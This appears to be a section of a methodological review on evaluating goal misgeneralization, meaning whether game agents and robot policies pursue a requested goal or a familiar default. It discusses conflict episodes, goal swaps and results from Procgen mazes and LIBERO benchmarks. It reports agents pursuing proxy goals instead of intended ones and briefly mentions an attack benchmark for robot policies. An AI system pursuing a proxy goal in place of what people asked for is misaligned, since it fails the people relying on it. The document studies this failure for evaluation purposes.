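In SCAN, an evaluator can measure the share of familiar errors by checking how many wrong answers match the correct answer to a training command. Some short sequences will match by chance, so it helps to shuffle the actions in the wrong answers and check those too. If the real errors match far more often than the shuffled ones, the network is falling back on what it knows.

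The published evidence on SCAN only partly answers this. In a typical "turn left" run, Lake and Baroni found 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else with "and" or "after". The network failed on "jump right and turn left" but got "jump right and turn left twice" right. The errors clustered on certain requests, but the clustering does not show which wrong actions the network produced. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarizes a study of convolutional networks, which did better than recurrent ones on SCAN but made unsystematic errors, which suggests partly learned rules more than a default. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes failures to biases that networks memorize from the training set. If so, many errors should look like training answers, which the lookup could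 confirm.

The equivalent check in gSCAN is to compare the agent's final position with the target's, as Qiu and colleagues did. On "cautiously" commands, the agent reached the right cell in 97.9% of cases, although it never produced a correct action sequence. When told to pull while spinning, it reached the right cell in 88.2% of cases. The agent was pursuing the requested object but failing to act in the requested manner.

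When the target was to the south-west, it never reached the right cell but got the row or column right in about 78% of cases. The baseline of Ruis and colleagues typically walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn, even though its attention was on the correct cell. That looks like an inability to produce an unfamiliar sequence of turns. These three splits have some of the lowest scores in the table but show little sign of default-goal collapse.

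### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, applied the same idea to a simulated robot arm. They placed an apple, an orange, a mug, a Rubik's cube and a marker in five small regions of a table and asked for one of them. Each object appeared in three of the five regions during training and in one of the other two during the test. The policy was SmolVLA, a small VLA with 0.45 billion parameters, and each result comes from 100 episodes.

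| Object and region | Held the requested object at the end | Grasped any object at some point | Ended within 5 cm of the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Never paired in training | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The design rules out several other explanations for the failures. The policy could match the words to the objects, since it always reached the requested object in the familiar regions. It had also reached into every region for other objects. A difficult grasp might explain the drop in success, but not why the arm ended up near the requested object in only 2% of episodes. In at least 29 of the 100 episodes, the arm grasped something and finished away from the requested object.

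The measures do not show where the policy went instead. It may have gone to a region where the requested object used to stand and taken whatever was there, or it may have preferred some other object. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policy completely failed to recombine known objects and regions, which fits either explanation. The perfect score in familiar regions is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because if each region holds one object, the training rule allows fewer than 20 of the 120 possible arrangements, few enough for a policy to memorize. The result shows that a complete failure of this kind can happen, but it covers only one small policy and one kind of movement, so it does not show that such failures are typical.

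### Changing the layout and the wording separately

*RoboFollow* separates two sources of novelty, layout and instruction, that accumulate across the levels of *LIBERO-X*. Its level L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 keeps the instruction but swaps objects, L2 keeps the layout but combines known words in a new way, and L3 makes both changes. In one example, the robot trains to pick up "the rightmost cube", which is red. At L1 the red cube has changed places with a blue cylinder, and at L2 the robot is told to pick up "the red cube", a phrase that never occurred in training. Guo and colleagues ensured that training included every movement the tests require.

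They score each stage of an episode twice. The *Intent Score* measures whether the robot went for the right object, place or route, even if it then fumbled, and the *Execution Score* measures whether it completed the step. The table shows pi-0.5's Intent Scores, as percentages, for two of the four task groups, both with the task instruction and with an empty instruction.

| Tasks | Instruction | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
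|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | Given | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Spatial relations | Empty | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Object properties | Given | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Object properties | Empty | 16.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 19.3 |

Clumsiness cannot explain the failures, because intent fell steeply. On object properties, pi-0.5 coped fairly well with swapped objects, but with a new phrase in an unchanged scene it scored only 9 points higher than with no instruction. On spatial relations, moving the objects lowered scores more than changing the words did. The older pi-0 fell from 98.2% to 0% on these tasks when the objects swapped places, even though it had trained on the instructions. A low Intent Score does not show whether the robot pursued the scene's default or something else, so testers also need to record which object the robot chose.

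Guo and colleagues also ran a pilot on a physical robot. They gave pi-0.5 eight instructions from training and eight held-out ones, five times each. It succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with the training instructions and 6 of 40 with the held-out ones. They caution that the two sets were not matched for difficulty or type of task. Four of the training instructions asked the robot to stack objects, compared with two of the held-out ones.

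Their counts for each instruction show that the robot failed all ten trials of the two held-out stacking tasks, both of which involved the blue cylinder. But it had succeeded in only one of ten trials when stacking the same cylinder under training instructions, so those failures are almost no evidence of how it handles new wording.

The picking tasks provide better evidence. The instructions imply four objects: a large red cylinder, a small red cube, a large blue cube and a small blue cylinder. If so, the robot picked up the red cylinder in all five trials that called it "the larger red object" and in none that called it "the larger cylinder". It failed all 15 trials that described the red cube in new words, and in one of them it tried to take the blue cube. Yet it could pick up both cubes when the instruction named them by position (3 of 5 and 5 of 5 trials). Five trials per instruction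 is thin evidence, but it suggests that the wording caused the failures rather than the robot's grip. A matched test would plan such pairs in advance, using a familiar and an unfamiliar description for the same object in the same place.

### Goals the agent met before fine-tuning

The SCAN and gSCAN networks were trained from scratch, so a count of the training data covered everything they had learned from. Robot policies usually start from a pretrained model, which experimenters then train further, or *fine-tune*, on their own tasks. Emukpere and colleagues did this with publicly released models. A goal missing from the fine-tuning data may still have occurred in the pretraining data, which few evaluators can search.

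This leakage makes success harder to interpret. In *LIBERO-X*, pi-0.5 reached 7.2% on unseen objects, while the other four policies stayed at or below 2.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute its general robustness to pretraining on internet-scale data and to its planning of subtasks. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they compared finished policies that differ in many respects. Some of the "unseen" objects may also have appeared in pi-0.5's training data.

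A robot policy may still fail to follow an instruction even if its underlying model has seen the words before. Guo and colleagues asked several vision-language models 20 questions about the colours and positions of objects in one of their scenes. PaliGemma, on which pi-0.5 is built, answered one correctly, and Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19. Yet a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B had an Intent Score of only 6.3% after objects swapped places and 31.1% with new phrases. When a policy fails but its underlying model seems to understand the words, not knowing the words is a poor explanation for the failure.

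An evaluator can limit leakage by holding out arbitrary pairings, such as a particular mug and the fourth region of a simulated table. Pretraining data contains mugs, but probably not that pairing. Made-up words are even less likely to leak, but the evaluator has to teach them first. In a small translation experiment, Lake and Baroni taught a network the invented adjective "daxy" through 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy". The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", compared with all eight for "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions. If the agent sees too few examples of a new word, the test measures whether it can understand the goal rather than whether it pursues it.

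Another option is to run the pretrained model on the held-out goals before fine-tuning, if it can control the robot at all. If the model already succeeds at a goal, that goal was never new. The same run can also reveal habits that counts from the fine-tuning data would not predict. The policy may have learned a wrong movement in pretraining, even if the movement looks random compared with the fine-tuning demonstrations, so the evaluator should add any recurring behaviour of the pretrained model to the list of expected defaults. Before this check, the evaluator can accurately describe these goals only as "held out of fine-tuning".

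## Building episodes in which the requested goal and the familiar goal conflict

After choosing a held-out goal and writing down the expected default, the evaluator still has to arrange a scene in which the two call for different behaviour. If a robot that tends to fetch the bowl is asked for something to eat soup from, it will pass whether or not it used the request. A *conflict episode* is a test episode in which pursuing the default goal does not satisfy the requested one. In the formula for accidental success, it brings o, the chance that the default goal satisfies the request, close to zero.

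### Two designs from animal learning

Psychologists faced this problem in experiments with rats in the 1940s. Suppose a rat always starts in the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food in the west arm. It may have learned to go to that place or to turn right at the junction, and its behavior in training is the same either way. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021), a review of these experiments, explains that researchers then start the rat from the south arm for one trial. The rat goes west if it learned the place and east if it learned the turn.

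Researchers argued for a decade over whether rats naturally learn a place or a turn, and found that they learn both. With food as the reward, most rats went to the place after limited training but repeated the turn after extensive training. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* reproduces data in which rats shifted from the place to the turn between probe trials on day 8 and day 16. Rats were more likely to go to the place when there were plenty of landmarks around the maze, and more likely to repeat the turn when the surroundings were bare or the rats were stressed. A probe trial therefore shows only what an animal does after a certain amount of training in certain surroundings, and the same limit applies to a conflict episode used to test a machine.

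*Outcome devaluation* makes the usual reward less attractive without changing the scene. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Before each test, the mice could drink freely for 45 minutes. On one day they got the flavour they had worked for, and on another day they got the other flavour. They then had ten minutes with the lever but no rewards, so they couldn't learn from new outcomes. Mice with two days of training on the final schedule pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Mice with seven days showed no significant difference between the tests, which the researchers interpret as habit.

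The other flavour controls for fullness. The mice had drunk their fill on both days, so a difference in pressing reflects the value of one particular reward. Researchers can also check that the devaluation worked. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* did this by offering rats both foods after the test and measuring how much of each they ate.

### The coin, the cheese, the gem and the keys

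Langosco and colleagues applied the idea to machines by modifying games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, so that two goals coincided in training but diverged in the test. Their agents learned by reinforcement from the pixels on the screen and did not see the test levels during training.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end of the level | The coin is at a random reachable spot | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
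| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the upper right corner | The cheese is at a random spot | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with line | The goal is a yellow diagonal line at a random spot | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line are at random spots | Went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102) |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

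The 89% excludes mazes in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. In the keys game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests. Each chest used up one key, and the test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The goals conflict over priority, since an agent that hoards keys can still open every chest, only later. An evaluator who checked only whether the chests were open at the end might miss the problem. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

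The coin test showed that the agent pursued something other than the coin, but "move right" and "go to the end wall" would both explain its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports "move right". Evaluators can use the same approach whenever two familiar goals would explain a failure equally well.

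Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level. The coin therefore had some influence on the agent, and their claim that it generally ignores the coin completely is slightly too strong.

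Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of baseline when they repeated the gem-and-line test in smaller mazes. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first in about 20% of episodes. An agent that always wants the gem should therefore reach it first only about 80% of the time, and one that never wants it about 20%. If q is the share of episodes in which the agent pursues the gem, the observed share is about

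0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,

so an observed 65% would mean that the agent pursued the gem in 75% of episodes. Some agents in their experiments exceeded 80%, which suggests that they were avoiding the other object, perhaps because they took it for a wall.

Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin was in a random place during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. However, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a few per cent was not always enough in similar games. An evaluator should therefore search the training data for episodes in which the two goals conflict by accident, because even a few may have taught the agent to handle the conflict in the test.

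### What a goal input changes

None of these agents was told its goal. The intended goal existed only in the reward function and the designers' minds, so the researchers had to alter the world to create a conflict. Nothing in the maze agent's training indicated whether the colour or the shape of the yellow line mattered, so choosing the gem was a reasonable guess.

If the agent understands a request, it knows which goal the user wants. The evaluator can also create a conflict by changing only the request and leaving the scene as it is. Fang and colleagues did this in LIBERO-CF, where the targets in fifteen of the tasks are objects that used to be in the background.

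*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) adds two more kinds of conflict. In one, the robot has to place a familiar object somewhere unconventional but physically possible, using movements it already knows. In the other, the request changes after the robot has started acting on the previous one. Earlier versions of the policy often continued with the first object once the gripper was close to it. The researchers suggest that this came from the training demonstrations, in which a gripper that reaches an object nearly always goes on to grasp it.

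The strength of the conflict can vary within a single episode. *DeRail* compared the actions a policy would take under four different instructions, given the same camera image. The four actions were nearly identical in some states and clearly different in others. An evaluator who changes the request midway should record how far the arm had moved, because a late change tests the robot's ability to abandon a movement as well as its attention to the request.

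The familiar behaviour may also be tied to the instruction rather than to the scene, as with the robots that reached for an object's old location. Changing the instruction would not expose that habit. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) keeps the instruction and mirrors the scene, so that the memorized movement goes to the wrong side. It uses these scenes for training, but its two requirements also apply to tests. The new scene must require a different action, and the robot must be able to see the difference.

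### When a level separates two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal definition of conflict. It uses the following symbols, in slightly simplified notation:

- θ is a *level*, one complete layout of the world.
- π is a policy.
- R is the reward function for the true goal, and R̃ is the reward function for the *proxy goal*, which the agent might pursue instead. In a test of a goal-conditioned agent, these are the requested goal and the default goal.
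- V(π; θ, R) is the expected return, the average over episodes of the sum Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, counted from zero, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less.
- Opt(θ, R) is the set of policies with the highest return in level θ under R.
- C is a loss, zero or larger, that the evaluator is willing to overlook. Opt_C(θ, R) is the set of policies whose return is within C of the highest.

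A level is *non-distinguishing* if

Opt(θ, R̃) ⊆ Opt(θ, R),

which means that every perfect way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a perfect way of pursuing the true one. It is *C-distinguishing* if

Opt(θ, R̃) ⊈ Opt_C(θ, R),

which means that at least one perfect way of pursuing the proxy goal loses more than C on the true goal. With C = 0, every level is one or the other. With a larger C, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal costs something but never more than C.

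In a small example maze, a mouse starts at one end of a corridor of four squares: the start, A, B and the corner. A side square, D, opens off A. The true goal gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches the cheese, and the proxy goal gives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the corner. The episode continues after either. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward on the first move is worth 1, on the second 0.9, on the third 0.81, and so on.

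| Cheese at | What a corner-seeking mouse does | Its return for the cheese | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Walks to the corner, passing B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D | Walks to the corner and stays there | 0 | 0.90 |
| D | Walks to the corner, then comes back for the cheese | 0.59 | 0.90 |

With the cheese at B, every mouse that takes the shortest route to the corner gets the cheese on its second move, which is as early as possible. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, and getting the cheese there is no evidence that the mouse wants it. However, a mouse that is perfect at the true goal may not be perfect at the proxy, since it can take the cheese and then turn back.

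With the cheese at D, both corner-seeking mice achieve the proxy goal perfectly. One loses the full 0.9 on the true goal, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9. The other collects the cheese on its sixth move, for 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and loses only 0.31. Because the loss depends on the mouse, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. The second mouse would also pass a test that checked only whether it ate the cheese before time ran out.

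The same scene can serve as either kind of level for a goal-conditioned agent, depending on the request. When the cheese is at D, asking for the cheese creates a conflict but asking for the corner does not.

### Rules for building conflict episodes

Placing the target at random does not guarantee that the two goals conflict. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent that had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They looked for a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. In a follow-up analysis, Peli Grietzer generated 10,000 runs and found a decision square in only 5,239 of them. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of those. If it also reached the cheese in every maze without a decision square, its overall success rate would be 85%, but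 nearly half of the runs would not show which goal it was pursuing.

The following rules make a conflict episode easier to interpret:

1. Make both goals visible to the agent. Langosco and colleagues' agents received a picture of 64 × 64 pixels, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the picture to this size erased the line in about half of the levels they sampled and the gem in about a fifth. They therefore call the original preference for the gem relatively weak evidence. Evaluators should inspect the agent's own input, not the version on their screens.

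2. Make sure that both goals are within reach. A scripted controller can confirm this before the test. To build its mirrored scenes, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* replayed the mirrored movements and kept only the demonstrations that succeeded. If some levels are impossible, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test, the evaluator needs to know the highest score an agent could get.

3. Give the two routes similar costs. In Mini and colleagues' mazes, three distances were enough to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. When the researchers lengthened the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the agent became less likely to turn towards it. A share such as 71.4% thus depends on the mazes as well as on the agent.

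4. Keep each goal off the route to the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed all dead ends from their mazes so that the agent could always go around the unwanted object. Agents still stepped on it by chance, so the invisible-object baseline remains useful.

5. End the episode at the first goal the agent reaches, or record which one it reached first. Otherwise, a mouse that visits the corner and then returns for the cheese counts as a success.

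6. Counterbalance the positions. If the requested object is always on the left, an agent that always goes left gets a perfect score. Swapping the two objects in half of the episodes brings that score down to 50%. The requested object should also stand somewhere other than its usual place in training, because some robots return to that place from memory.

7. Match each conflict episode with one that has no conflict but is otherwise as similar as possible.

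Ramanauskas and Şimşek retested the original gem result under better conditions, using 5 × 5 mazes and pure colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on 1,000 levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

A screen produces yellow by mixing red and green light. The researchers concluded that an agent's choice between the gem and the red line depended on which of these colour channels it had learned to use to detect the yellow line. Some agents relied mainly on red, some mainly on green, and many seemed to use both. An agent that relied on the green channel would respond to a green line but not a red one. Across agents trained on plain black backgrounds, a preference for green over red lines accounted for about half of the variation in the choice between gem and red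 line (R² = 0.56), so the explanation is probably incomplete. Good conflict episodes can establish that an agent went for the gem, but further episodes are needed to find out which of the gem's features attracted it.

### Whether the strange scene explains the failure

The main objection to these tests is that a conflict episode is unusual. Langosco and colleagues' agent had never seen a coin in the middle of a level, so it may have run past the coin because the scene confused it, not because it was pursuing the end of the level.

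Unusual scenes confuse some agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and one of them performed much worse when the maze contained two white lines, although either would have earned the reward. In experiments on rats, a probe trial that alarms the rat could itself produce the habit that the experimenter is looking for, because stress alone makes rats more likely to repeat a practised turn.

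Confusion often looks different from pursuit of a familiar goal. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that loses its capability when the contrast of its images is altered. An agent that dodges every obstacle on its way to the end of the level has clearly kept its skills. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used episode length to measure whether agents had kept their skills, since a trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps and a random one in about 96. Most of their agents stayed quick when choosing between the red line and the gem, but some became much slower when the line was blue. An evaluator could not treat those slow agents' choices as preferences.

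The matched control more directly tests the objection that the conflict scene is too strange for the agent to act competently. For a goal-conditioned agent, the evaluator keeps the scene unchanged, with both objects in place, and requests the default goal. If a robot succeeds in 47 of 50 control episodes but takes the default object in 38 of 50 conflict episodes, the scene is evidently not too strange for it. If it succeeded in only 20 of the 50 control episodes, the scene could explain many of its failures.

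A test of an agent without a goal input needs a control that changes the world as little as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested policies on 122 mazes that had the same walls and starting square and differed only in where the cheese was. The two goals don't conflict when the cheese is in the corner, but they do in most of the other mazes. The layout of the walls therefore can't explain a difference in performance between the corner maze and the others.

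The control doesn't rule out the possibility that the agent falls back on a familiar goal whenever something is new, however strongly the scene suggests that goal. When the evaluator requests the default goal, the combination of scene and request is one that appeared in training, but the combination in the conflict episode is new. To test whether newness is the cause, the evaluator can make equally new requests in a scene where training included several tasks equally often. If the agent follows new requests there but not in scenes with one dominant task, the dominant task is the likelier cause. Xie and Alanwar's policy fits that pattern, since it followed other instructions in the LIBERO-Goal scene but not in the LIBERO-Object scenes. However, its training had included those instructions in the LIBERO-Goal scene, so the two sets of requests were not equally new.

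Success in the control also shows only that the agent can reach the default goal, not that it could have reached the requested one. Either the novelty of the request or the scene could trigger a collapse to the default goal. Someone trying to fix the robot needs to know which, to decide whether to break the link between a scene and its usual task or to train on more varied requests in general. The distinction matters little to someone who just wants to give the robot new requests, because every new request brings the same novelty.

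## Changing the goal while the scene stays the same

A robot that takes the wrong object in a conflict episode may have ignored the request, but the evaluator can't tell from one run how the robot would have responded to a different request. The evaluator can find out with a *goal swap*, which means restarting the same scene from the same starting state and changing only the requested goal.

### How to run a goal swap

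1. Save the scene, including the position of every object and the robot's posture. Fix the random seeds as well, because policies such as pi-0.5 turn random noise into movements and can act differently from the same start.
2. Run the original request. This confirms that the agent can act competently in the scene.
3. Restore the saved state and change only the request, to a goal that is achievable from there.
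4. Restore the state again and run it with no request. This shows how often the agent reaches the alternative goal anyway.
5. In every run, record which goal the agent pursued and which it completed. Check the success conditions of all the tasks in the scene.
6. Repeat from many starting states and with several seeds.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* used this design on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen layout. From each of 200 starting states, the researchers asked NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 for a task other than the one LIBERO assigns to that state. The robot completed the requested task in 96.0% of episodes. With an empty instruction, it completed that task from the same states in only 5.0%. In 183 states the robot completed the task only when asked, and in one state only when not asked.

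Let B(s, z, g) be what the agent does from starting state s, with random numbers z, when the goal is g. A goal swap compares B(s, z, g) with B(s, z, g′), so only the goal can explain a difference. A test in a new scene compares B(s, z, g) with B(s′, z′, g′), and a failure there could come from the new goal, an awkward position or an unfamiliar background. The two goals may still differ in difficulty, so a failure after a goal swap can reflect a lack of skill.

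On a physical robot, nobody can restore a scene exactly. Fang and colleagues moved the objects at random and ran ten trials per instruction, so on the real robot they compared averages instead of matched runs. Even in a simulator, one matched pair is weak evidence. In the LIBERO-Goal study, the outcome from a single starting state often changed with the random seed, although the overall rates were stable.

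### What to request instead

The choice of new request determines what the evaluator can learn.

| New request | Example | What the run can show |
|---|---|---|
| Another goal from training in this scene | "Turn on the stove" in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen | Whether the request selects among tasks the agent learned there |
| A feasible goal that training never paired with this scene | The ketchup, in a scene where the robot always took the milk | Whether the request can redirect the agent away from a familiar goal |
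| An absent object | A bottle that is not on the table | What the agent does when it cannot comply |
| An impossible action | "Eat the cream cheese" | The same, with every named object in view |
| A neutral sentence | "Do something" | Whether words that name no task still set one off |
| Nothing | An empty string | Which goal the agent pursues by default |

Only a feasible request can produce clear evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. Infeasible requests help to identify the agent's default goal and show whether it ever stays still.

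Infeasible requests are also harder to score. *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark of attacks on robot policies, includes contradictory descriptions ("red blue cup"), impossible movements (moving a drawer upward) and incompatible positions (to the left and right at once). A robot that picks up a blue cup when asked for a "red blue cup" has arguably followed part of the request. These commands are slight edits of ordinary ones, so a robot that carries out the ordinary command may simply have missed the edit.

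An evaluator who gives a model an empty instruction should check what text the model receives. LeRobot, a software library for robot policies, by default replaces an empty instruction to GR00T N1.7 with "Perform the task."

Asking for only part of a familiar task can reveal a habit that other goal swaps don't. Fang and colleagues trained pi-0.5 to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, then asked for the apple alone. The robot often added the banana as well. If the episode had ended as soon as the apple was on the tray, the test would have counted an accidental success as a real one.

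### Requesting a goal that is new to the scene

Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF applies this kind of swap to 50 tasks in LIBERO scenes, with 50 trials per task. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only in the background during training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the one the robot learned to take in that scene.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) asks for sequences of steps that involve new targets.
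- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

Every episode counts towards both "faithful" scores for the requested task and "biased" scores for the scene's original training task. The table gives the averages over the four suites, in per cent.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched original object | Completed original task |
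|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| pi-0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| pi-0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

All four policies completed the original task far more often than the requested one. In about 18% of episodes, pi-0.5 touched the requested object but did not complete the task, and a lack of skill may explain some of those failures. It rarely failed the original task after touching that task's object, which it touched in 65.6% of episodes, completing the task in 60.9%.

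The averages hide large differences between suites. On CF-Spatial, pi-0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes, compared with 39.3% for the newer pi-0.5 and 6.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. On CF-Object, none of the three exceeded 11.4%. A robot can also touch both objects in one episode. On CF-Long, pi-0.5's two touch rates add up to 110%, so neither rate alone shows which goal it ended up pursuing.

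The maps of pi-0.5's grasps on CF-Spatial are also mixed. An unfamiliar instruction redirected some grasps but not others, so Fang and colleagues describe the failure as a matter of degree that varies between policies.

Their tests on a physical robot suggest that it also matters whether the objects differ in position or in appearance. With the three white cups, pi-0.5 did little better when asked for the right cup (3 of 10 trials) than for the left one. With three drinks that differed only in appearance, it went for the Sprite in 10 of 10 trials and the Fanta in 9 of 10, even though its training had been equally lopsided, with most of the practice on the Coke.

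Another scene had identical cans of corn on the table, on a plate and in a bowl. The robot had practised mainly with the can on the table. When asked for the can in the bowl, it went to the bowl five times and to the plate five times, but never to the table. The five errors were therefore not default-goal collapse, which could not have been determined from a count of failures alone.

### The same swap on other policies

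Jiang and colleagues ran a narrower swap on LIBERO-Object, changing only the name of the object to pick up and keeping the type of movement and the destination the same. Besides two VLAs, they tested two *world-action models*, which learn to predict video of what will happen as well as to choose actions. FastWAM predicts video only during training, whereas LingBot-VA learns to predict future frames and actions jointly. The table gives percentages of trials.

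| Policy | Went for original object | Completed task with it | Went for requested object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| FastWAM | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 84.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Learning to predict video evidently did not prevent the failure. It also occurred outside simulation, on physical robots, where GR00T N1.7 went for the requested object in 4.2% of trials and completed the task with the original object in 90.8%.

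The new word still affected pi-0.5. It completed the task in about 80% of the trials in which it went for the original object, compared with 98.2% under the original instruction. The new word seems to have disturbed the movement more often than it changed the target.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, varied more than the object. They wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, checked in the simulator that each was physically possible, and ran each for 20 episodes. pi-0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the 40 original tasks but only 21.4% on the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3% when the request named a new object, 11.0% when it described a different bowl by its position, and 31.7% when it asked the model to open a drawer. When the request changed only the destination, pi-0.5 failed all 260 episodes.

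Hou and Zhao recorded only success, so their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the model almost completely ignores descriptions of the destination. A robot that carried the bowl towards the stove and dropped it would score zero, and one that took it to the usual plate would also score zero. Of the 13 destination tasks, 12 used scenes from LIBERO-Spatial, whose training tasks all share one goal. Their comparison with other policies is weaker still, because their version of pi-0 succeeded in only 48.3% of episodes on the original tasks, about half the rate that Fang and colleagues measured.

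Four studies have now tested pi-0.5 on requests for a different object in LIBERO-Object scenes, with very different results.

| Study | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 5.8% | 66.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Xie and Alanwar | 28% | 30% |
| Hou and Zhao | 37.7% | not recorded |

The choice of requests may explain much of this spread. Hou and Zhao's success rates for new objects ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task, so a different selection could easily change the average. The studies may also have used different trained versions of pi-0.5. In Xie and Alanwar's test, the robot completed neither the requested task nor the scene's usual one in 42% of episodes, so failing the request does not always mean completing the usual task. Every study found that pi-0.5 failed most of the new requests, but "pi-0.5 collapses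 on LIBERO-Object" is too crude a summary of these results.

### Requesting another goal from the same scene's training

The results are almost the reverse when the new request is another task that the policy learned in the same scene. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* tested this on LIBERO-Goal with NVIDIA's version of GR00T N1.7 and a version that the researchers fine-tuned themselves on just 20 demonstrations of each of the ten tasks. NVIDIA's version completed the newly requested task in 96.0% of episodes and the researchers' version did so in 92.0%, almost the same as their success rates with the original instructions. They completed the original task instead in 0.0% and 0.5% of episodes, respectively.

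Yet the same two policies never kept the arm still when the request was impossible. When told to do things like "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", NVIDIA's version completed one of the kitchen's ordinary tasks in 73.0% of episodes, and the researchers' own version did so in 61.0%. The researchers tested requests for absent objects only on their own version, which completed an ordinary task in 63.5% of episodes.

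When given an empty instruction, all six policies in the study started moving in every one of 200 episodes. Five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed one in only 2.5%, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200. An evaluator who recorded only completed tasks might have concluded that SmolVLA was waiting for an instruction.

Different policies had different default goals in the same kitchen. NVIDIA's GR00T usually put the bowl on top of the cabinet, while the researchers' version favoured putting the wine bottle on the rack. pi-0.5 and two other policies usually put the bowl on the plate. A default goal therefore depends on the policy as well as the scene, and an evaluator has to measure it again for each trained version.

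The researchers also tried to teach GR00T N1.7 to hold still when it wasn't given a task. During fine-tuning, they replaced 15% of the instructions with blanks, neutral sentences or random letters, and trained the robot not to move in those cases. The three resulting policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes with such inputs. But when the request named an object that wasn't in the scene, they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. The policies had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but they hadn't learned to check whether a task is possible.

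The researchers also compared a policy's first chunk of movements under a given instruction with its first chunk under an empty one. If the difference was no larger than random noise usually produces, they held the robot still. This worked well for five policies, but it wrongly stopped pi-0.5 on 22% of valid instructions. The blocked requests came mostly from three tasks, one of which was pi-0.5's default. That is expected, because a policy may move much the same way whether a user requests its default goal or nothing. An evaluator who uses this comparison to detect ignored requests should leave out requests for the default.

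### Why the two kinds of swap give different results

GR00T N1.7 went for the requested object in 1.3% of Jiang and colleagues' trials on LIBERO-Object but completed the requested task in more than 90% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal. Xie and Alanwar's results for OpenVLA-OFT show the same contrast.

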